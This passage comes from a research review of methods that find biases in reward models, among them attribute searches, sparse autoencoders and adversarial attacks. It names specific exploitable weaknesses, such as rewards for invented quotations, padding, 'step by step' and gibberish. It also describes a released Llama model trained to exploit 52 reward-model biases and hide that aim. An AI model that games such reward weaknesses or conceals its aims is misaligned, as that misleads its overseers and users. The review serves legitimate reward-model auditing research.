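On RewardHackBench, ordinary training pairs alone produced more than half of the gain for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B. For the Skywork model, the named biases added 0.4 points over ordinary pairs, or four of the benchmark's 967 test pairs, which is too small to mean much. The named biases made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench, where they accounted for most of the gain for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B.

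The HARVE method, by comparison, starts from the benchmark's own categories. It takes the three or four legal categories in which a reward model does worst and uses a small set of examples to find the directions in the model's internal state that are associated with its errors. It then removes those directions from the last layer, much like the repairs of Fein and colleagues and BiasReducer. Calculated from the published figures, its overall accuracy on the same test is 78.8 per cent for FsfairX, up from 71.8, and 80.5 for RM-Mistral-7B, up from 71.0. RewardExplainer improved the two models by about as much without examples from the benchmark, although the methods differ in too many ways for a strict comparison. Shuang Liu and Mengnan Du worked on both papers, so a test on a benchmark from another group would be more independent.

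These tests all use fixed responses. He and colleagues didn't train with the repaired reward or use it to select responses, and Lamparth and colleagues showed that only doing so can reveal whether a bias has moved somewhere else.

### What a name adds to a failure case

Naming the attribute behind a failure lets researchers test whether the same preference appears on other prompts. Wang and colleagues checked their 17 candidate attributes on new prompts and rejected seven, whereas there is no comparable test for a single misspelt refusal. Naming a preference also lets people decide whether it is a fault. When He and colleagues grouped RM-Mistral-7B's preferences into 15 general patterns, some were reasonable, such as pointing out a false premise or breaking a procedure into steps.

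Naming an attribute also makes targeted repairs possible, such as Fein and colleagues' correction for length bias. Liu and colleagues note in their BiasReducer paper that methods for editing a reward model without retraining it usually need someone to specify the bias first.

A reward model can sometimes be repaired without naming its biases. Pathmanathan and Huang retrained their reward models on unexplained failure cases, and the models became more resistant to several kinds of edit. No published experiment described here compares the two approaches on the same reward model, so it isn't clear which works better. Failure cases can also include faults that are hard to describe, or that affect too few prompts to show up in an average.

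### Names that miss the cause

The name given to an attribute can be narrower than the reward model's actual preference. Wang and colleagues note that the preference for unsourced quotations is probably a special case of a preference for invented details. A developer who trained a reward model to penalise only unsourced quotations might leave it rewarding invented dates and statistics. The search encourages narrow names because making an attribute more extreme usually lowers J. For example, "extra spacing" became "triple spaces", which the judge rated lower, although the reward model may favour other kinds of extra spacing too.

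An attribute's name can also describe something that only accompanies the cause. Many of the answers that Wang and colleagues edited were very short refusals. In one printed example, the original answer to a question about sneaking into a concert is "I can't fulfill that request." The rewrite adds the attribute, advice about mistakes that get people caught, in a 24-word sentence that makes the answer nearly six times as long. The reward model may give short refusals low scores and score them higher when almost anything is added. The same could be true of the reporting steps, the suggestion of a mental health professional and the quotation from an official, because the printed examples of the last two also add a sentence to a short answer.

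Adding advice to a five-word refusal makes it much longer, even if the rewriter is told to keep the length about the same. Using several rewriters doesn't help, because they all have to add a sentence. A better control would add a neutral sentence as long as the advice to the same refusal and compare the two gains. If the neutral sentence raised the score by as much as the advice, the bias would be against short refusals. Wang and colleagues found that another language model, given the original and the rewrite, identified the attribute essentially correctly in 93 per cent of cases. This shows that the attribute is visible in the rewrite, but not that it changed the score.

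*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) deals with a similar problem in text classifiers. As in the search by Wang and colleagues, a language model proposes surface patterns, but it writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false. The code can check whether an edit has removed the pattern without using another model. UNMASK then tests whether removing the pattern lowers the classifier's confidence in the label that usually goes with it.

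This last step matters because a pattern in the training data may not affect the model. In a standard dataset of sentence pairs, for example, the word "never" is much more common in pairs labelled as contradictions, but a classifier trained on the data may not rely on it. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on this dataset and found that BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they tested, while RoBERTa relied on six. In film reviews labelled by sentiment, they found patterns in the data but none that the classifiers used, and training against those patterns didn't help.

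## Finding attributes in preference data and in the model's internals

A language model that proposes attributes can name only the differences it detects as it reads. Another approach computes the differences first and names them afterwards. Researchers turn each response into a long list of numbers, look for patterns that recur across thousands of these lists, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and have a language model describe each pattern. They have applied sparse autoencoders to the preference data that reward models learn from and to the internal states of the reward models themselves.

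### Sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents text as vectors, each a list of several thousand numbers. Many researchers think that a concept such as refusal corresponds to a direction in this space of numbers rather than to any single number, which makes a vector hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, write the calculation as

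z = TopK( W_enc (x − b) )

x̂ = W_dec z + b.

Here x is the original vector and x̂ is the network's reconstruction of it. The list z records how active each feature is, and TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training chooses the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offset b to minimise the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖².

The network learns without being given labels or concepts. Because only K features can be active at once, it does best when its dictionary contains directions that recur often.

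Suppose a vector has two numbers, K is 1, the offset is zero, and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For x = (3, 4.1), the features' activities are 3, 4.1 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.1 = 5.08. TopK keeps only the largest, so z = (0, 0, 5.08). The reconstruction is (3.048, 4.064) and the loss is 0.0036. If the texts that activate the third feature most strongly are all apologies, "apology" is a reasonable name for it. A language model usually reads those texts and suggests the name.

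Real dictionaries are much larger. For Llama 3 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, Zhang and colleagues used 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active at once.

### What people chose in seven datasets

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, apply this tool to preference data. They run both responses in each pair through an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector of 1,536 numbers that reflect its meaning. They subtract one vector from the other and train the autoencoder on the differences, so each feature stands for a way two responses can differ. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of it and negative when response B does. They train a separate autoencoder for each dataset, with only 32 features, about four of which are active per pair. Using more features mostly added near-duplicates.

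GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what separates the responses. GPT-5-mini then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with its values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass. To find out which ones go with people's choices, they fit

P(A chosen) = σ( α + βz + γℓ )

for each feature, where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β measures how strongly the feature goes with being chosen. Including ℓ stops a feature from getting credit just because it accompanies longer answers.

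The table shows some of the findings. The last column gives the change in a response's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the feature than the other response, with length held constant.

| Dataset | What the response does | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
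| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | stresses environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | uses slang or informal language | +7 |

LMArena is a website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs with large values of the refusal feature, they found that correct refusals of toxic requests had lost to unsafe answers. They then trained a small reward model on the LMArena votes. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, it picked the right answer 8.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the feature, a newly trained model reached 46.2 per cent, with no significant loss on the benchmark's other parts.

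The first reward model correctly learned what LMArena's visitors preferred, so it fails only when judged by a standard that gives safety more weight than they did.

The datasets also contradict one another. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena and less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix preference datasets, and a reward model trained on such a mixture gets conflicting training signals about the same attribute.

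The 32 features capture much, but not all, of what makes choices predictable. Movva and colleagues measure prediction on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same data averaged 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67 per cent of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93 per cent on LMArena but only 30 per cent on HH-RLHF, where the features scored 0.587 and the reward model 0.789. A classifier that used the full embeddings scored 0.647 there, so about half of the signal was already missing from the autoencoder's input. Embeddings are also unlikely to reflect whether an answer is correct, so the researchers removed questions about mathematics and code. The method would therefore not find a preference for confident wrong answers to such questions.

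Annotators in the Community Alignment dataset sometimes wrote down why they chose a response. A language model judged that at least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60.4 per cent of cases. With four random inactive features, the figure was 33.3 per cent, so the matching was lenient, but the gap is large.

Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model reads preference pairs and proposes principles, much like the attribute proposals described earlier. They took ten features or principles from each method on each of five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be general, such as answering directly and with specifics, and missed the votes against refusals on LMArena. In a single regression on both sets, 34 features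 and 21 principles remained significant, so each method found things the other missed.

### Patterns written as code

UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's method for text classifiers, looks for patterns that a computer can check exactly, such as "more than 300 words". GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and writes each pattern as a line of Python. UNMASK runs every pattern on the whole sample, tests on 70 per cent of the data whether the pattern is associated with a label, and keeps it only if the association also holds in the other 30 per cent. On the dataset of sentence pairs, it reduced 625 proposed patterns to ten.

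In a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, the dataset's makers had marked eight demographic groups by hand, such as Muslims and black people. UNMASK's patterns covered six of them, although the method did not use those marks. The ten words that simple word counts associated most strongly with the toxic label were all insults and covered none of the groups.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery and validation stages on RewardBench 2, a test set of prompts with better and worse responses. They measured each association with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a response with the pattern is the better one divided by the same odds for a response without it. In the mathematics part, half of the responses containing "step by step" were the better ones. The odds ratio was 3.75, so about 21 per cent of the other responses were the better ones.

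The number of patterns UNMASK found varied widely between parts of the benchmark. It found 163 in the Focus part, where long responses and bullet points went with the worse answer, and 61 in the safety part, where apologies went with the better one. None of the 95 candidates survived in the part that tests precise instruction-following. The Ties part had 195 patterns, including the presence of Harry Potter house names. That pattern probably comes from a single question, so it may not be general even though it is significant.

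Ravuru and Srivastava say the pipeline recovers known biases of reward models, but this experiment included no reward model. It only shows which surface patterns separate good from bad answers in the benchmark. Relying on many of these patterns is not a fault. For example, when a prompt asks for someone's personal information, a refusal is usually the better answer, so a reward model should score it higher. Patterns like "step by step" are more suspicious, because a wrong solution can contain the phrase too. A reward model could use it to do well on the benchmark without checking the mathematics.

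A researcher would need UNMASK's causal stage to find out whether a particular reward model does this. That stage edits the pattern out of examples and measures how much the prediction changes. A second language model checks that each edit leaves the correct label unchanged, and a person who audited 100 accepted edits found that 94 left it unchanged.

This stage can miss a real effect when examples are scarce. The pattern with the highest odds ratio in the sentence pairs, 10.01, failed the test on both classifiers. Removing it lowered the predicted probability of the associated label by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two patterns that passed on BERT. The test had only 27 pairs, and Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that it had a 34 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. They count the pattern as unused, although "undecided" would be more accurate.

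The method also misses anything that nobody can write as a line of code, including topic and style. For example, Wang and colleagues found that a leading reward model rewards invented quotations from officials, which would be hard to detect with this method.

### Why the data doesn't settle what the model learned

Descriptions of preference data show what a reward model could have learned, but it may have learned something else, because several rules can fit the same choices. The Community Alignment annotators marked down responses that stressed sustainability. Movva and colleagues doubt that the annotators dislike the subject, because 75 per cent of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-wing. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on these pairs might learn to penalise irrelevant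 material, or it might learn to penalise sustainability even when the user has asked about it. Only testing the reward model can show which it learned.

The data also provides no evidence about attributes that never differ within a pair. If no pair contrasts normal spacing with triple spacing, the effect of triple spacing on the reward has to come from somewhere else, such as the language model the reward model was built on. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from different base models on identical preference data and got different values. Analysing the data therefore can't replace examining the reward model.

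### Features inside a reward model

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) made one of the first attempts to do this with sparse autoencoders, in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*. They built autoencoders with 32,000 features at each of six layers of an open reward model, which had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on part of HH-RLHF. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues made a brief trial on much smaller models in *Early Experiments in Reward Model Interpretation*.

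To find the features that matter for the score, they used the 2,000 pairs with the largest gap between the two responses' scores. Removing every feature in turn and rescoring would take too long, so they began with an approximation:

change in score from removing feature i ≈ −zᵢ × ∂r/∂zᵢ,

which multiplies the feature's activity by the slope of the score r with respect to it. One pass through the network gives this estimate for all the features together. They shortlisted 300, removed each of these for real and measured the change. Then they wrote new prompts and answers to check whether they had understood the feature.

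Several of the features look like faults. One was active on "I don't know", and removing it raised the score of a preferred response from 4.79 to 6.02. In a test prompt, "I don't know" scored below both a joke and an unrelated statement that Paris is the capital of France. Other features lowered the score for web addresses and for repeated text. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, and so did telling the user "You're right" and admitting to a mistake.

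Removing the features usually explained only part of the difference. Even with the top five web-address features removed, responses with addresses still scored lower than the unrelated fact about Paris. One reason may be that an autoencoder is trained to rebuild the internal state, and nothing in that training rewards preserving the score. In the earlier example, suppose the last layer's weights are (−40, 30). The original vector (3, 4.1) scores −120 + 123 = 3, but the reconstruction (3.048, 4.064) scores −121.92 + 121.92 = 0, even though the loss was only 0.0036. Riggs and Brinkmann suggest also training the autoencoder to preserve differences in score.

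A reader asked whether using the features was better than looking at high-scoring answers, guessing what they have in common and editing an answer to check. Riggs replied that features help generate guesses and also reveal unintended changes. Someone who shortens an answer to test for length bias may also remove the final full stop, and a punctuation feature would show this. But the study didn't include the simpler method, so it can't show which method finds more.

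The reward model was also weak, as Riggs acknowledged. Another reader said it would be surprising if a reward model used for ChatGPT had the same faults. Some of the test phrases were unlike anything in the training data. It would be strange for a chatbot to say "Thank you. No problem!" in a single answer, so the phrase's high score may reveal little about how the model ranks ordinary responses.

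### Scores made of features

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem of lost scores by building a new reward model, SARM, whose score is a weighted sum of the features:

r(x, y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M.

They first train an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using ordinary web text. They then replace the layers above that layer with the autoencoder's encoder, and train the remaining layers and the weights w on preference pairs. GPT-4o names the features by reading responses that activate them. One feature, for calculations and programming, has a weight of +0.000801, so an activity of 500 would add about 0.4 to the score. A developer who thinks this is too much can lower the weight without changing the scores of responses that don't activate the feature.

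Zhang and colleagues report that SARM outperforms conventional reward models. Its features are easier to inspect, but it can be unclear from their names what they represent. The description of the calculations feature also mentions narrative elements with a technical theme, and a positive weight on it could reward correct mathematics or merely text that looks mathematical. SARM also explains only its own scores, so a company would learn little about what is wrong with its existing reward model by training SARM.

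*SparseRM* (2025) likewise builds a small preference model from selected features of Google's Gemma 2 9B. On a test of truthfulness, its ten most important features included ones for untrue remarks and disagreement, but also one for joking and pranks. These features come from the language model, and a separately trained reward model may not rely on them.

Two other methods do examine a given reward model. *SAFER* (2025) trains an autoencoder on the model's hidden states, rates how relevant each feature is to safety and keeps those with the top rating. It then tests these features by using them to corrupt or clean preference data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for features behind contradictory preferences. The researchers change a response without changing its meaning, by paraphrasing it or adding a pattern or a hidden trigger. They then use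 an autoencoder to isolate what they call unstable features, which predict people's preferences but are brittle under such changes. A preference that changes under paraphrase is a clearer sign of failure than a high weight, since a paraphrase shouldn't change which response is better.

Wang and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders before settling on their search with a language model. They looked for undesirable features that raise the reward model's score. They report that these initial experiments "were not as fruitful", but they still think the approach is viable. Their target, Skywork-V2-8B, is a much stronger reward model than the one Riggs and Brinkmann studied, so its faults may be harder to see in individual features. Nobody has yet run both methods on the same reward model and compared the biases they find.

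## What prior knowledge the alternatives still need

Steering a policy, training an adversary, asking a language model for suggestions and reading a reward model's features can all uncover failures that nobody had listed, but each method still relies on knowledge that people supplied in another form. A useful comparison of the methods covers what the researcher supplies, what determines that an answer is bad, and which answers the search can reach.

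| Method | What the researcher supplies | What decides that an answer is bad | Where it searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list (Jiang and colleagues) | Fifteen attributes and pairs of responses | Nothing in the flip rate; a person who reads the rewrites | Rewrites along the listed attributes |
| REFORM | Labelled preference pairs and two policies that learned from them | Which policy wrote the answer | Text that those policies find fairly likely |
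| Adv-RM | Prompts, a starting policy and another reward model | A low score from the other reward model | Text that the adversary learns to write |
| Bias search (Wang and colleagues) | Twenty topics, and models that write and edit answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5, then the researchers | Attributes of sampled answers, and variations on them |
| RewardExplainer | Preference pairs, some from collections of reward hacking | Human labels, then GPT-5.5 | Differences between two given responses |
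| UNMASK | Labelled examples | The labels | Patterns that fit in a line of Python |
| One-token search (Christian and colleagues) | A question with a wide range of good and bad answers | The researchers, with help from outside word lists and rankings | Every one-token answer |

### Where the knowledge comes in

Pathmanathan and Huang call their search "preference-distribution-agnostic", meaning that nobody has to describe what people prefer. It still needs labelled pairs, which record what people prefer. Those labels also provide the standard of good and bad for the policies that write the answers. Without labelled pairs, that standard would have to come from the reward model being tested.

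The researchers also tested the repaired reward model with a short attribute list, four edits they chose by hand. Two of them, capitals and misspelling, are common in the text the search produces. The test shows that the repair carries over to those edits, but not whether it helps with changes that neither the search nor the researchers came up with.

Bukharin and colleagues describe Adv-RM as the first successful attack on leading reward models that uses no human domain knowledge. That is true of the attack itself, since nobody tells the adversary about punctuation or gibberish. But the attack relies on a second reward model, trained on people's choices, for evidence that an answer is bad. For two of the three targets, the second model was Llama-Nemotron-70B, which has a weakness for gibberish. If either target shared that weakness, the search would probably have missed it.

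Wang and colleagues look for any kind of bias, but only within 20 topics that they wrote by hand. They chose some topics to cover common uses and others because they thought the situations might draw interesting responses. All ten confirmed biases came from five sensitive topics, such as conspiracy theories and unethical behaviour. Python debugging and TikTok ideas produced candidates that failed the final test, and the other 13 topics, including medical advice, school mathematics and workplace emails, produced no candidates. A researcher who had chosen 20 kinds of office work might have concluded that the reward model had almost no biases.

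RewardExplainer learned partly from earlier collections of reward hacking and from instructions that named typical shortcuts. The test on each proposed behaviour doesn't check whether rewarding it is a mistake. In one example from He and colleagues, the prompt asks to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, and the correct answer is v = −1. The reward model gave 4.81 to a step-by-step answer that ended with v = 24 and 2.39 to one that said only "v = 4". Explaining the steps passed both edits, so it does raise the score. But both answers are wrong, and the edits can't show whether rewarding the steps is a mistake.

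He and colleagues therefore look for faults where the reward model disagrees with human labels, so the method depends on the labels being accurate. Suppose the reward model is right on 85 per cent of pairs, 20 per cent of the labels are wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent. The reward model and the label then disagree on 0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 29 per cent of pairs, and the reward model is right in more than half of those cases.

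### Two towns with the same data

None of these methods can identify a failure without an outside standard. Suppose people in one town prefer whichever answer has more useful content, while people in another prefer whichever is longer. A company shows both towns the same 1,000 pairs of answers, and in every pair the longer answer also has more useful content. Both towns pick the longer answer every time, so the two datasets are identical, and training a reward model on each with the same settings produces the same model.

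Suppose a search finds that adding empty sentences to an answer raises its score by 1.0. This is a bias in the content town, where people gain nothing from the extra sentences, but the reward model is right in the length town. A procedure that uses only the reward model and its training data has the same inputs in both cases, so it must give the same result for both towns and be wrong about one of them, however large the search.

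REFORM's two policies learn from the same pairs, so they would also be the same for both towns. Adv-RM's second reward model could tell the towns apart only if it had learned from suitable people, and the method doesn't check that. A language model judge such as Claude would probably call the padding a bias in both towns. Wang and colleagues note that their definition can be applied to any two models, and that it then returns whatever one rewards and the other penalizes, even if neither model is better. The biases their search finds are disagreements between the reward model and the judge, and they are errors only if the judge is right.

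Real data can resemble the towns' data. In the safety part of RewardBench 2, Ravuru and Srivastava found a pattern for apologetic refusals that appeared only in the better answers. Those pairs can't show how a reward model should score an answer that apologises but then helps with the harmful request.

The company could settle the matter by writing a concise answer and a padded one with the same content, and asking 25 people in each town to choose. If 70 per cent of people in the content town and 30 per cent in the length town prefer the concise answer, the majority of the 25 in each town would differ from the town's majority less than 2 per cent of the time. A search of the reward model can show which pair to ask about, but the answer has to come from the people.

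### What the theory of invariant features adds

Researchers have studied a similar problem in classifiers. A feature is invariant if it causes the label, so its link with the label stays the same across environments, or sources of data. A spurious feature only accompanies the label, and its link with the label changes between environments. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that researchers can't tell from mixed data which features are invariant without an added assumption or further information.

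Their example has two features and a label, each 0 or 1. In one version, the label copies feature A 75 per cent of the time, and feature B copies the label 80 per cent of the time in one half of the data and 90 per cent in the other, or 85 per cent overall. In the other version, the label copies B 85 per cent of the time, and A copies the label 80 per cent of the time in one half and 70 per cent in the other, or 75 per cent overall. Once the halves are mixed, both versions give the same data. For example, both features match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75 per cent of cases in each version, even though A causes the label in the first and B causes it in the second.

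Lin and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits in two colours. In one dataset the digit's shape determined the label, and in the other its colour did. In the test images, they changed the misleading link between the label and the feature that didn't determine it. The table gives percentage accuracy on those images.

| Training method | Uses the true environments | Shape is the cause | Colour is the cause |
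|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

LfF and EIIL both aim to avoid spurious features without knowing the environments. EIIL did well only on the dataset in which shape is the cause, and LfF only on the one in which colour is, because each method has a built-in assumption about which features are spurious. A search for reward model failures "without prior knowledge" may likewise rely on an assumption that happens to fit the reward models its developers tried.

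However, the theorem doesn't transfer directly to preference data. In the digits example, the misleading feature follows from the label, but when people compare two finished answers, length and content are both fixed before anyone votes. If a researcher can measure both, and the pairs include every combination of the two, the votes can separate their effects. In the content town, length would not predict votes among pairs with equal content. The two towns produce identical data only because no pair separates length from content.

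The theorem fits better when the label is fixed before the text is written, for example if a developer marks every answer from a stronger model as preferred. The answer's style then depends on the label, much as the colour does in the digits data.

### How little extra knowledge might be enough

This suggests a good objection to the two-town argument. If the only problem is that the pairs never separate two attributes, more varied pairs would solve it, and nobody would need to know in advance which attributes matter. Lin and colleagues also show that the extra information can be easy to obtain. In one experiment, their method had to tell from a photograph whether a person was smiling, in data where smiling was correlated with gender. It was given no information about gender, only other annotations such as hair colour and eyeglasses. With seven such annotations, accuracy on the worst test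 set rose from 47.6 to 67.3 per cent. IRM, which used gender to define the environments, reached 75.0 per cent.

Many failures can also be found without knowledge of a particular population. Neither town would prefer the strings of multilingual gibberish that one leading reward model scored far above GPT-5's answers. A few general assumptions, such as that a correct solution is better than a wrong one and that a paraphrase shouldn't reverse a ranking, would be enough to find many failures in almost any reward model.

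The objection is right that a search doesn't need an attribute list, but it still needs a standard for judging which response is better. Someone has to label the more varied pairs, and even the general assumptions are claims about what people want, though few people would dispute them.

The easily obtained information that Lin and colleagues use must also meet two conditions, which they prove are necessary for their method. The true cause must predict the label equally well in every group that the information defines, and each spurious feature's link with the label must differ between at least some groups. In preference data, the obvious groups are different sets of people, and the first condition can easily fail. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes help an answer win on Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. A method that looked for stable links would discard jokes as spurious, even though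 Reddit's users may actually like them.

### Planting biases to count the misses

A researcher can measure what a search misses only by knowing everything it could have found. Nobody knows this for real reward models, so Wang and colleagues planted biases in one and measured recall, the share of planted biases that the search finds.

They used three attributes that a text-matching rule can detect: opening with a word like "Sure" or "Certainly", using section headers, and using lists. One ordinary reward model served as both the target and the judge. When a response had the planted attribute, they added a fixed amount to the target's score and subtracted it from the judge's. They also added random noise to both scores to stand in for everything else that affects them. Then they checked whether the language model that proposes attributes named the planted one.

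It still did so when the noise was much larger than the planted signal. This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the language model might mention lists, headers and cheerful openings whatever the scores were. They are among the best-known habits of chatbots, and Wang and colleagues infer that the model also proposes attributes that don't separate high scores from low ones. Running the same test with no planted bias would show how often it mentions them anyway.

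How common the attribute was in the sampled answers mattered much more. Recall was highest when a good share of the answers had the attribute and a good share lacked it, and it fell when the attribute was very rare or very common. A simple calculation shows why. If a fraction f of answers have the attribute and the language model compares k answers to one prompt, the chance that the group includes answers of both sorts is

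1 − f^k − (1 − f)^k.

Comparing the answers in a group can reveal an attribute's effect only if some of them have the attribute and others don't. With four answers, the chance of this is 88 per cent when half of all answers have the attribute, but only 19 per cent when 5 per cent or 95 per cent do.

Wang and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so the recall figures are rough. If the search names the attribute in five of ten runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 24 to 76 per cent. The test with planted biases also covers only the step that proposes the starting attributes, so it doesn't measure how reliably later rounds find new ones. Those rounds can find attributes that are rare or absent in ordinary sampled answers. Five of the 17 final candidates, including triple spaces, appeared in 0.0 per cent of those answers.

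The triple-space bias also happens to provide a measure of the search's recall. When Wang and colleagues tested it on all 20 topics, it raised the score on 13, but their list of candidates includes it for only one, political opinions. Unless they removed other finds as duplicates, the search missed the bias on 12 of the 13 topics. If the search has a one in 13 chance of finding a bias on each topic where it exists, it would find a bias that exists on 13 topics at least once about 65 per cent of the time, but would usually miss one that exists on a single topic. An estimate from one bias is very rough, but it gives some reason to doubt Wang and colleagues' view that they probably missed no obvious and pervasive biases.

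A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret without a test of this sort. Ravuru and Srivastava's method found nothing in the part of RewardBench 2 on precise instruction-following. They point out that this could mean there are no surface patterns or that the method's lines of code can't express the ones that exist.

Comparing two different searches of the same reward model would give another estimate of how many biases it has, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one search finds ten biases and another finds eight, with four in common, the second search has found 40 per cent of the first one's ten. Its eight are therefore probably about 40 per cent of the total, which would be 20. The two searches found 14 between them, so about six would remain. If both searches relied on the same judge or the same language model for proposals, they would tend to miss the same biases,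 and the true total would be higher.

### Biases from auditing exercises

Three planted attributes make a small test. Work on auditing, in which investigators try to discover a model's hidden aims, offers a much larger set. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit supposed biases of reward models and to hide that it does so. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 such biases, including rewards for putting chocolate in recipes, adding needless decimal places and ending an answer with film recommendations.

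They then sampled several answers to each prompt and used a classifier to count the biases that each answer had a chance to exploit and did exploit. They trained the model with direct preference optimisation to prefer the answers with the highest counts. They left five biases out of this stage, and the model also came to exploit those more often. After further training to hide its aim, the model almost never revealed it under automated questioning.

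The known list of biases is useful for testing searches of reward models. The biases are in a language model that exploits them, and no real reward model in the exercise has them. But Sheshadri and colleagues released their training data, so a researcher could train a reward model on the high-count and low-count answers, confirm which biases it had learned, and see how many of them each search recovers. Many of these biases apply only to certain prompts, so the test would also show how much a search depends on its choice of topics. For example, a search without recipe prompts can't find the bias toward chocolate in recipes.

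Odd biases like these would be hard for a language model to guess from general knowledge of chatbots, unlike a bias toward lists or headers. But a model trained on the published list might recognise them, so a new set of biases would be safer.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to plant biases directly in the reward. The reward comes from a language model judge that scores answers against a rubric, or list of criteria. The experiment combines this clean score with a preference for particular words, an output format, phrases of blessing or self-praise. Planting biases helps because real systems have several entangled biases and an unobservable true reward, which makes failures hard to study. Since the clean score remains available in the experiment, a researcher can train a policy on the biased reward and measure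 how far the two scores diverge.

### Why the published success rates can't be compared

Nearly every group reports a success rate, but the rates count different things.

| Researchers | What counts as a success | Attempts behind each result | Score without any real finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | At least one rewrite reverses the ranking, rightly or wrongly | 15 per response | 0 for unedited text |
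| Pathmanathan and Huang | The new response scores on the wrong side of its rival | 1 | 31 or 37 per cent for unedited preferred responses |
| Bukharin and colleagues | The target prefers the adversary's response and a judge prefers the other | 4 in the simulation, with the most promising kept | Depends on how alike the responses are |
| He and colleagues | Adding a behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score | 1 per behaviour | About 25 per cent for random, independent changes |
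| Wang and colleagues | An attribute passes tests on the reward model and the judge | 320 per topic | Close to 0, by design |

Adv-RM's 100 per cent against Skywork-Gemma-27B is the share of pairs in which the reward model disagreed with human judges. RewardExplainer's 48 per cent on FsfairX is the share of proposed behaviours that moved a score in the expected direction, and those behaviours may be reasonable to reward. The two figures therefore don't show that Adv-RM is twice as good.

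The definition of success can change the result even within one study. In their simulation, Bukharin and colleagues found that similar responses could meet their ordinary definition by chance, so they added a stricter one. It requires the attack to score above average with the target and fall among the worst few per cent by the true standard. On test prompts, the method that swaps words for synonyms succeeded 18.8 per cent of the time under the ordinary definition and never under the strict one. Adv-RM succeeded every time under both. For real reward models, where the true standard is unavailable, they used only the ordinary definition.

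The two studies also treat close calls differently. Bukharin and colleagues show each pair to a language model judge in both orders and count a preference only if the judge makes the same choice both times. Wang and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side. Close calls would therefore lower the attack success rate in the first study and move the judge's figure towards 50 per cent in the second.

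Pathmanathan and Huang also calculate the reversal rate from the scores alone and report separately whether the new responses kept their class. Their figures therefore do not give the share of real failures, which are responses that both reverse the ranking and keep their class. If 60 per cent of responses reversed the ranking and 60 per cent kept their class, the share that did both could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent.

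A fair comparison would run each search on the same reward model and prompts, with the same number of reward scores and the same people checking the results. It would include some planted biases to measure recall as well as the share of reported failures that are real. It would also count failure cases separately from biases. A search that returns 1,000 unpunctuated answers has found many failure cases but perhaps only one bias, which another search could report as the single result "favours answers without punctuation".
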